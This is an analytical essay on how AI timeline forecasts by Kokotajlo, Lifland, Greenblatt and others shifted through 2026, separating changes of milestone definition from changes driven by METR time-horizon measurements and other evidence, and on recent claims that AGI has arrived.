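| December 2022 | 2027 | "Overall timelines" shorter than in 2021 |
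| November 2023 | 2027 | Automation of 99% of jobs that were then fully remote |
| February 2024 and January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | The intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | "Our timelines", compared with the *AI 2027* scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |

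Kokotajlo's stated probability for 2040 rose by only ten percentage points, from 30% to 40%. He didn't give median dates himself; his group later worked out 2070 and 2050 as medians that might fit those probabilities. Turning the ten-point rise into a 20-year shift requires a guess about how he would have spread the remaining probability over later years.

The series then drops from 2050 to 2030 within a year, as the milestone changes from HLMI to a point of no return. Humanity could lose the ability to change course before any AI matches top experts at everything, so some of this drop may come from the change in definition. Working out how much would require the date he would have given for HLMI in November 2020. The drops from 2070 to 2050 and from 2050 to 2030 account for 40 of the 43 years the series fell between 2018 and 2022.

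The later moves are safer to read as technical. In December 2022 Kokotajlo wrote that his timelines had shortened since August 2021, when his median was about 2029. He didn't name a milestone, but he was comparing his own views, so he presumably had the same one in mind for both dates. In January and February 2025 he gave medians for "AGI" and explained why the date had moved from 2027 to 2028. The next move, to December 2030, is probably technical too, because by then his group was using "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

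Eli Lifland's forecast history also changes milestones, from transformative AI in his 2021 entry (2060) to AGI in the later ones. In April 2025 he got his AGI date of 2031 by adding a year to his median for the superhuman coder.

### From the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder

The superhuman coder was the main milestone of the forecasts published with *AI 2027*. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the Automated Coder (AC). Both milestones need AI to do all of a company's programming, but AC requires far less output. The AI only has to match the company's actual programmers working without AI, rather than a much larger and faster team, and it may use 5% of the company's computing power.

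The group's new model forecast the superhuman coder three to five years later than the old model did. Because the forecasters compared the two models' dates for the same milestone, the change of milestone did not cause this delay. With every parameter at Lifland's median value, the old model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they did not, while the new model gave December 2031.

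With Lifland's parameters, the new model's median for AC was late 2030. Comparing the old date for the superhuman coder with the new date for AC would therefore have understated the delay by about a year.

The forecasters also estimated how much each change to the model contributed to the five-year version of the delay:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
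| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |

The two years in the first row come mainly from correcting mistakes. In the old model, if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though discoveries usually get harder to make. A bug also caused the model to overestimate how much AIs short of the milestone would speed up research.

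New measurements of AI performance account for only 0.6 years of the delay, or about an eighth. They showed time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The whole delay is technical, since the milestone stayed the same.

The model's dates also moved further than the forecasters' own. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. When it gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, his own median was 2030. Kokotajlo's was 2028. In December 2025 he wrote that he still felt AC was less than five years away, but that he was mostly following the model instead of his intuition.

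### The four-year delay in the newspapers

A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that the new model's headline was "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and that the forecasters had lost some trust because of it. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the dates similarly.

Comparing an old mode with a new median, as the newspapers did, can make a forecast seem to slip when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027. The cumulative chance is 47% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030, so the median is 2030. A newspaper that reports the mode one year and the median the next will announce a three-year delay.

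A fair comparison uses one person, one milestone and one statistic. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030. His median for coding automation moved from 2028 to late 2029, but the milestone was also redefined to be easier. Under the original definition, his coding median would probably have moved by more than a year and a half.

### The April 2026 revision

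Three months later the dates moved earlier again. Besides bringing Kokotajlo's median for AC forward to mid-2028, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The definitions stayed the same, and the forecasters listed their main reasons:

| Reason | What changed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| METR released version 1.1 of its time-horizon tasks | The measurements | Technical |
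| METR had tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence about AI | Technical |
| Time horizons double every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), not 5.5 | Belief about the pace | Technical |
| AC needs a time horizon of one year at 80% success, not three (Kokotajlo only) | Indicator requirement | Disputed |

Adding up an effect for each row would count some evidence twice, because the new tasks and models were part of the evidence for the faster doubling time.

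Lifland's forecast offers a rough check on how much the lower requirement mattered. His date moved slightly more than Kokotajlo's, although the update mentions no change to his requirement, which had been 125 years in December. Faster progress alone could apparently move a date that far. But Lifland's date was also further away, so the same speed-up would bring it forward by more. Measured from April 2026, the time remaining fell by about 28% for Lifland and about 38% for Kokotajlo, which fits Kokotajlo having adopted both a faster pace and a lower requirement.

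### Splitting the April revision with constant doubling

A simple calculation shows how to split a revision like Kokotajlo's. It is an illustration and not the AI Futures Project's own model. Assume that the current time horizon at 80% success is 1.5 hours and that a working year has 2,000 hours, so the requirement falls from 6,000 hours to 2,000. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches *H* hours is:

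wait = *d* × log₂(*H* / 1.5)

Reaching 6,000 hours takes almost 12 doublings, and reaching 2,000 takes about 10.4. The waits in months are:

| Requirement | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 hours | 65.8 | 47.9 |
| 2,000 hours | 57.1 | 41.5 |

Together, the lower requirement and the faster pace shorten the wait by 24.3 months. If we count the lower requirement first, it accounts for 8.7 months and the faster pace for the other 15.6. If we count the faster pace first, it accounts for about 18 months and the lower requirement for the other 6.3. The lower requirement therefore accounts for between 26% and 36% of the revision, depending on the order.

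Cutting the requirement to a third always removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, whatever the starting horizon. The time saved depends on how long those doublings would have taken. If growth is faster than exponential, as Kokotajlo expects, the final doublings are the quickest, so removing them saves less time.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 5.5 or 4 months, the whole revision is 12.8 months, and the requirement accounts for only 2.1 to 2.8 of them. Kokotajlo's published date moved by roughly 18 months, between the totals for the two growth curves. Under both curves, most of the revision comes from the change in pace.

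### Whether the lower requirement changed the milestone

The technical reading is based on AC's wording, which never mentioned a time horizon. The horizon requirement was only Kokotajlo's estimate, and in December he had openly wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or AC would need one of 100 years.

An estimate like this might also fall for good reasons as people learn more about AI. Another reader of the December model pointed out that METR tests AI models with basic software tools. With better tools, an AI model might do the work of an engineering team at a lower measured horizon. Lifland replied that the concern was valid and that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable.

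The argument for calling the cut definitional begins with the fact that nobody can observe AC directly. A commenter on the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues asked how anyone would know AC had arrived, since a company may never have to choose between its engineers and its AI. In practice, the original model dated AC by finding when the trend reached the required horizon. Readers who want to check the forecast would therefore use that horizon as the test, and Kokotajlo made that test easier to meet.

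His stated reason, that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, doesn't settle the matter either. He may have learned that a model with a given horizon does more useful work than he had thought, which would be a technical reason to revise. Or a year of using coding agents may have led him to think it takes less to replace an engineering team, which would mean he had reinterpreted AC without saying so.

The requirement also depends on how a forecaster interprets very long horizons. A physicist who commented on the December model objected to growth that sends the horizon to infinity in finite time. The physicist argued that a human engineer might do ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI that reliably does ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Kokotajlo's group expects AI eventually to beat humans at tasks of any length, which no finite horizon would capture. In its reply, the group accepted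 steady exponential growth with a lower requirement as a reasonable alternative. Two people who agree about future AI can therefore choose different requirements because they interpret the measurement differently.

The technical reading is still better. If every change of indicator redefined AC, the milestone would have changed again in August, when the forecasters began using other measurements to estimate its date. But the cut is not evidence that AI is advancing faster, so any account of the revision should list it separately from the faster doubling time.

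### New indicators in August 2026

In August the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when AC will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so in the simple version they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

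Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in about May 2028, close to his April date. If uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would put AC in spring 2030.

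As one input, the forecasters cite surveys of Anthropic employees in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier figure is a median among employees chosen for their heavy use of the company's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth may come from the change of statistic or respondents. The forecasters did allow for employees overestimating their uplift, and Kokotajlo used a doubling time much longer than the two months the raw figures imply.

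All three indicators gave similar dates for AC, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for each method and ran them through the same model of AI research. The forecasters acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

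In August, the dates moved only slightly earlier. Even this small change may not be due only to technical factors, because the forecasts now also assumed no deliberate slowdown.

### A return to 2027 in November 2026

The largest recent revision came less than three months later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A company has a SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His median for the same milestone therefore moved at least a year earlier. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so the shift reflects a changed view of technical progress.

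The headline milestone changed at the same time from AC to SAR, which is harder. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so a coherent forecaster cannot expect SAR before AC. Anyone who compares Kokotajlo's April date for AC, mid-2028, with his new date for SAR will therefore underestimate how much his forecast shifted.

The update's subtitle says the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", which invites a comparison with the original scenario, but the definition of SAR has changed since then. In the April 2025 forecasts, SAR had to match a company's best researchers if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Since December 2025 it has only had to match the best researchers, so reaching it in 2027 would not fulfil the older forecast.

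The main cause of the revision was a METR report on Anthropic. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

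The forecasters responded in part by keeping only the model's simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date for SAR in these was February 2027. Such simulations were rare, so this date relies on combinations of parameters that the forecasters had considered unlikely. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations that didn't rely on the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters had not worked out why their model was wrong, and warned that they had written the update quickly.

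Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind the revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, saying the details could help competitors. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion objected that the report was "missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher alarmed by its findings, called for far more concrete evidence.

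A revision can also come later than the progress behind it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many forecasters were updating late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, a large revision in November does not mean that AI progress accelerated that month.

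### Ryan Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has published a forecast revision that separates the effect of a changed milestone from the rest of the change. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), he raised his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

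In a footnote, he gives more precise figures. He puts 26% on full automation, meaning that firing all the humans would slow the work by only about 5%. He puts 30% on "AI R&D parity", meaning that a company would be better off firing all the humans than going back to the AI of 2020. Parity is somewhat easier to reach than the milestone he used before. If his earlier 15% was for full automation, new information raised his forecast by 11 percentage points, and switching to parity added another 4. Comparing the old 15% with the new 30% would then overstate the effect of the new information by more than a third.

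Greenblatt's reasons were mostly about AI's performance. Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen AIs complete software projects that would take people months or years. He had expected AIs' time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, but he now thought they were about 20 times as long. He also listed counterevidence, especially that AIs' judgement was improving more slowly than their other skills.

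In the discussion of the April update, a commenter asked whether the measured trend could justify so large a change. The commenter calculated that the trend would bring a one-month horizon at 80% success only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had previously expected, yet Greenblatt had moved his median for full automation two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that he also expected AI to speed up research more, and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons to begin sooner. On this account, most of his revision came from expectations beyond the measured trend.

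Some of his changes involved no new evidence. He first told the April commenters that his views were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but after thinking more carefully, he corrected this and put himself close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI. He describes his probabilities as unstable and says he moved toward later dates during one week just by reflecting. Under the two-way split, such a shift counts as technical, although nothing about AI had changed.

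Redwood Research also published Greenblatt's warning about converting between milestones. His median for TED-AI is about 3.5 years after his median for parity, but he expects the typical gap to be only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The medians are further apart because each step could take a very long time, and these possibilities accumulate. Adding the typical gap to the median for parity would therefore give too early a date for TED-AI. In April 2025, Lifland added a year to his date for the superhuman coder, which could be the same mistake if the year was his estimate of a typical gap.

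### A smaller revision by Jack Clark

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has also explained a recent change of mind, though in less detail. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that in May he put the chance of AI training a more powerful successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that by October he thought "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, was more likely to become possible in 2027, having previously favoured 2028.

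The change sounds like a full year but could be much smaller. His May forecast gave 2027 and 2028 about 30% each, so if "by 2027" meant by the end of that year, a slight change could make 2027 the most likely year. He may also have changed the milestone, since self-improvement could become possible before any company lets an AI train its successor alone. To explain the change, he cited mathematical results that seemed creative and a test in which AI's ability to design experiments and interpret the results had been doubling about every three months. The test did not measure whether AI can choose the right research problem.

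### Criticism of the models

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so its forecasters can adjust the date in many ways. A researcher at METR built an alternative with 8. A revision to its forecast would be easier to trace because fewer inputs could have caused it. Assuming existing trends in computing power and software continue, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. That date isn't directly comparable with the dates for AC, which covers only coding.

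Naam makes a more basic criticism of the time horizon itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's measurements imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If he is right, a given horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to less useful work than it seems to, and forecasters should raise the requirement for AC instead of lowering it.

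Greenblatt's estimates help explain why he and Naam draw such different conclusions. He thinks time horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on easily checked software tasks, but two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Kokotajlo's entire cut to the requirement was also a factor of three. Forecasters who mention a "one-year horizon" therefore need to specify the kind of task, or readers could mistake a change in the forecaster's choice of tasks for a change in AI.

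### How far to trust the stated reasons

Forecasters don't always know why they changed their minds. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035 by mid-2024. He wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that he had forgotten exactly why, but suspected that the earlier move was partly due to GPT-4 and the later one partly due to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Kokotajlo attributed his move from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument by Lifland and a colleague, but added that he probably found it convincing because a slowdown in AI training had already shaped his intuitions.

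The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo announced his August 2025 median after a conversation with Greenblatt, and a year later he lengthened his estimate of uplift's doubling time partly because he deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland. When all three move in the same direction, they may be reacting to the same piece of evidence or to each other.

Published reasons can also be incomplete. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing toward somewhat shorter timelines and expected to revise his forecast in that direction within a few months. In April he moved his dates earlier, but the list of reasons did not mention the private information. It may have played no part, or it may have influenced his judgement of the public evidence.

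Reasons are more credible when a forecaster has announced in advance what would change the forecast. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept their pace or accelerated, or if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. In April, his group cited continued fast growth in time horizons and noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue was still on a trend of growing tenfold each year. Those reasons match his December tests, but the December list did not include a lower time-horizon requirement for AC.

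## Measured AI progress and near-term forecasts that came due

When a forecaster moves an AGI date, readers can check the stated reason by comparing the forecaster's short-term expectations with what AI has done since. Recent results should have beaten those expectations if the date moved earlier because AI is advancing faster than the forecaster thought, and fallen short if it moved later because AI disappointed them. The results must come from measures that a change in the definition of AGI cannot affect.

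If people whose short-term forecasts were about right move their AGI dates earlier, it becomes more likely that they have switched to an easier milestone. They may also have changed their minds through reflection or by correcting a model. This test works best when the same people made both forecasts, since a result that surprises one group may be what another expected.

### Two measures of progress

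METR's time horizon is one such measure. METR has an AI model attempt each of its tasks, mostly in software, several times. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour.

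The newest measurements are in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

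The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for that model in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, roughly what a forecaster would have predicted by extending the trend of 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since 2024.

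Progress inside Anthropic looks faster. METR found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The two findings are compatible because, as Naam points out, some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and because METR's figure includes unreleased models.

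### When the measuring instrument changes

A higher reading can also come from a new set of tasks. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, describes how it went from 170 tasks to 228 in January by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It also switched to different testing software, which mattered much less. The same models then got different 50% horizons:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
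|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models had not changed, but estimates for older ones fell and estimates for newer ones rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a doubling time that is 20% shorter means about 26% more doublings per year.

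Suppose someone compares GPT-5's reading on the old tasks with Claude Opus 4.5's on the new ones. The horizon seems to have grown 2.3-fold, more than it grew on either set of tasks. Because METR tested both models on both sets, the growth can be split in two ways:

320 / 138 = (214 / 138) × (320 / 214) = 1.55 × 1.50

320 / 138 = (320 / 289) × (289 / 138) = 1.11 × 2.09

In each line, the first factor is the effect of the new tasks and the second is the difference between the models. The new tasks account for a factor of 1.55 if measured on GPT-5 and 1.11 if measured on Claude Opus 4.5. The same ordering problem arises when splitting a changed forecast. The simplest solution is to compare models only on the same tasks. METR could do this for just 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, so its trend since 2019 still combines old readings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new readings for later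 models.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation had penalised steep curves, which made the 50% horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less, so multiplying every old figure by 0.8 would be wrong. A fair comparison takes both figures from the corrected results.

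A 20% cut in a measured time horizon is log₂(1 / 0.8), or about 0.32 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is about 1.3 months of progress. The uncertainty about a single model can be much larger. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the same rate. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early in the year could have been a statistical artifact.

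The interval was so wide because METR had too few long tasks. None took a person more than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of five research tasks. Better results on easy tasks could also lower the estimate, because they make the fitted curve steeper. If METR had counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

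Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used at the time. The November update added much longer tasks. The ratio of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would therefore reflect both the difference between the models and the change in tasks, the same problem that the January change caused.

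### Forecasts that AI beat

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score any AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, matching the forecast for 2030.

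The result is less surprising than it looks, because the set had only 15 hard problems. A commenter noted that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The record is also the best result of many models, so it is more likely to be high by chance. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and repeated misses in the same direction are less likely to be due to luck.

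In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

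To grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the record would have to double about every seven months, which was METR's trend since 2019. At the faster rate METR had measured since 2023, it would reach almost six hours. The median expert apparently expected AI to progress more slowly than it recently had.

METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and sometimes publishes much later, so the record in April was probably already out of date. The May reading therefore does not mean that the horizon doubled in 18 days. The forecast remains open until December 31. METR has changed its tasks since the survey, so whoever scores the forecast will have to decide which set of tasks counts.

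Researchers who study AI progress were surprised too. A METR researcher published forecasts for the year on January 14 and wrote a month later in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". According to Zvi, METR's November report on Anthropic surprised some of METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even the factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI alone is well above that range.

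The cause of that speed-up is disputed. METR attributed most of it to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Either way, progress was faster than Greenblatt expected, but Imas and Garicano's explanation gives less reason to think that AI will keep accelerating its own development.

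### A scenario that AI fell behind

The scenario in *AI 2027* projected much higher capabilities. In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. In a discussion started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Another pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, was about 75%, while the scenario projected 85% by the end of August.

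AI did not catch up with the time-horizon curve by the end of the year, since the record was only 1.5 hours the following April. The team that wrote the scenario graded progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. A development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about 37 months at 65% of that pace and 32 months at 75%.

These grades exaggerate any shortfall from what the authors expected. The scenario followed their modal date, and their medians were later, so AI could fall well behind the scenario without falling behind either author's median forecast. The old METR tasks may also have made the shortfall look worse, because GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by more than half on the new ones.

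AI therefore progressed faster than the median expert expected but more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The same results could be a reason to move the experts' dates earlier and the scenario's dates later.

### Which revisions the surprises support

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The LiveCodeBench result came between those surveys and was better than the median expert expected, which supports a technical explanation for the change. The Mythos reading could not have influenced anyone who answered before May 8, so its effect should appear in later surveys.

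Progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which supports the later dates its authors gave during 2025. The slower progress probably explains only part of the change, because most of the delay in their December model came from other revisions. Their later grade of 75% and the faster progress reported in 2026 support their moves in April and November to earlier dates.

The Metaculus question on weakly general AI fits less well. Its median moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while AI was progressing faster than the expert panel had forecast. This strengthens the case that the missing Turing test, or something else specific to the question, kept the median from moving earlier. But Metaculus forecasters may have expected even faster progress than the panel did and been disappointed by the same results. Their short-term forecasts from 2025 would help show whether they did.

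AI Impacts could apply the test to the jump in forecasts between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. If AI performed many of the surveys' specific tasks sooner than the 2022 respondents had predicted, a technical explanation for the jump would become more likely.

### Why a surprise does not fix the size of a revision

A better result than expected may mean that AI was further along than forecasters thought or that it is improving faster, and one result isn't enough to tell which. On the path implied by the median expert's forecast, the 80% time horizon would have passed three hours in early December, about seven months after METR published the Mythos reading. If AI was only further along, forecasters should move their AGI dates about seven months earlier. But if the horizon doubles every four months instead of seven, any given amount of growth takes 43% less time. For someone who expects AGI in 2050,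 24 years away, that could bring the date forward by ten years.

Even then, the forecast would move ten years earlier only if AGI depended entirely on the skills METR measures. If the forecaster thinks those skills account for only five of the 24 years, and other abilities and lower costs account for the rest, the same change in pace would move the forecast only about two years earlier.

A longer horizon also doesn't reduce the need for human work proportionally. METR (2026), a January note on the measure's limitations, explains that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more work. Horizons also vary by kind of task, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A milestone that requires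 AI to handle every occupation depends on the AI's weakest skills, which may hardly improve when its software skills do.

METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. A forecaster whose milestone requires AI to choose research directions should therefore revise their date less than one whose milestone covers only coding.

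Results from real work inside AI companies are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, the task length they could handle at a given success rate had apparently more than doubled in seven months. It was still far short of the work week on METR's tasks.

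The gap is even wider at 80% success. Naam estimates that AI can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tasks and the ECI give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and experts who know the work may be up to ten times as fast. A forecaster can therefore be surprised by how fast METR's horizons grew and still have reason to move their forecast for the automation of AI research to a later date.

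## Claims that AGI has arrived

On September 6, 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had also said "welcome to the AGI era". Many forecasters still put AGI years away. They may disagree with Huang about what Astra can do, or they may use "AGI" to mean a harder milestone.

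### Old definitions and new systems

One way to test a claim that AGI has arrived is to apply a definition written before the system existed, without changing it. If the system meets the definition, that milestone has already been reached and no longer needs a forecast. Anyone who accepted the definition but still expects AGI in the future must now mean something else by the term. They may have raised their standard, or the old definition may never have captured what they meant.

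The result depends on which old definition the tester picks. Scientific American describes a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, on which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI" because it matched or slightly beat unskilled people at many nonphysical tasks. An older proposal, the coffee test, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Astra would presumably qualify as emerging AGI on the DeepMind scale, but without a robot it would fail the coffee test. The comparison is most informative when the same person wrote the definition, said that meeting it would be enough to count as AGI, and now judges the new system.

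Huang's September claim can't be checked this way because he gave no definition. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion within five to 20 years. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered "I think we've achieved AGI" and pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Few AI researchers accept this criterion, and Huang was saying what he thought an AI could do, not describing a company that one had built. On an earnings call over the summer, he called AGI a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot.

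Huang also has a commercial interest. His September post said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Such an incentive is a reason to ask how he defines AGI, though it doesn't make his claim false.

### OpenAI's charter, clause by clause

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is easier to test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this definition has stayed the same since at least March 2019.

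The AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra replied that it did not meet that definition, because people could still do useful cognitive work that the model couldn't, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought better software around the model wouldn't fully solve this, since AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

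The vending machine example doesn't settle whether Opus 4.5 meets the charter's definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at "most" work, not all of it. To show that Opus 4.5 falls short, Cotra would have to argue that the same weaknesses affect at least half of economically valuable work. They might, since most jobs involve learning and remembering. The example is a better objection under Wikipedia's definition, which Cotra also cites and which covers "virtually all cognitive tasks".

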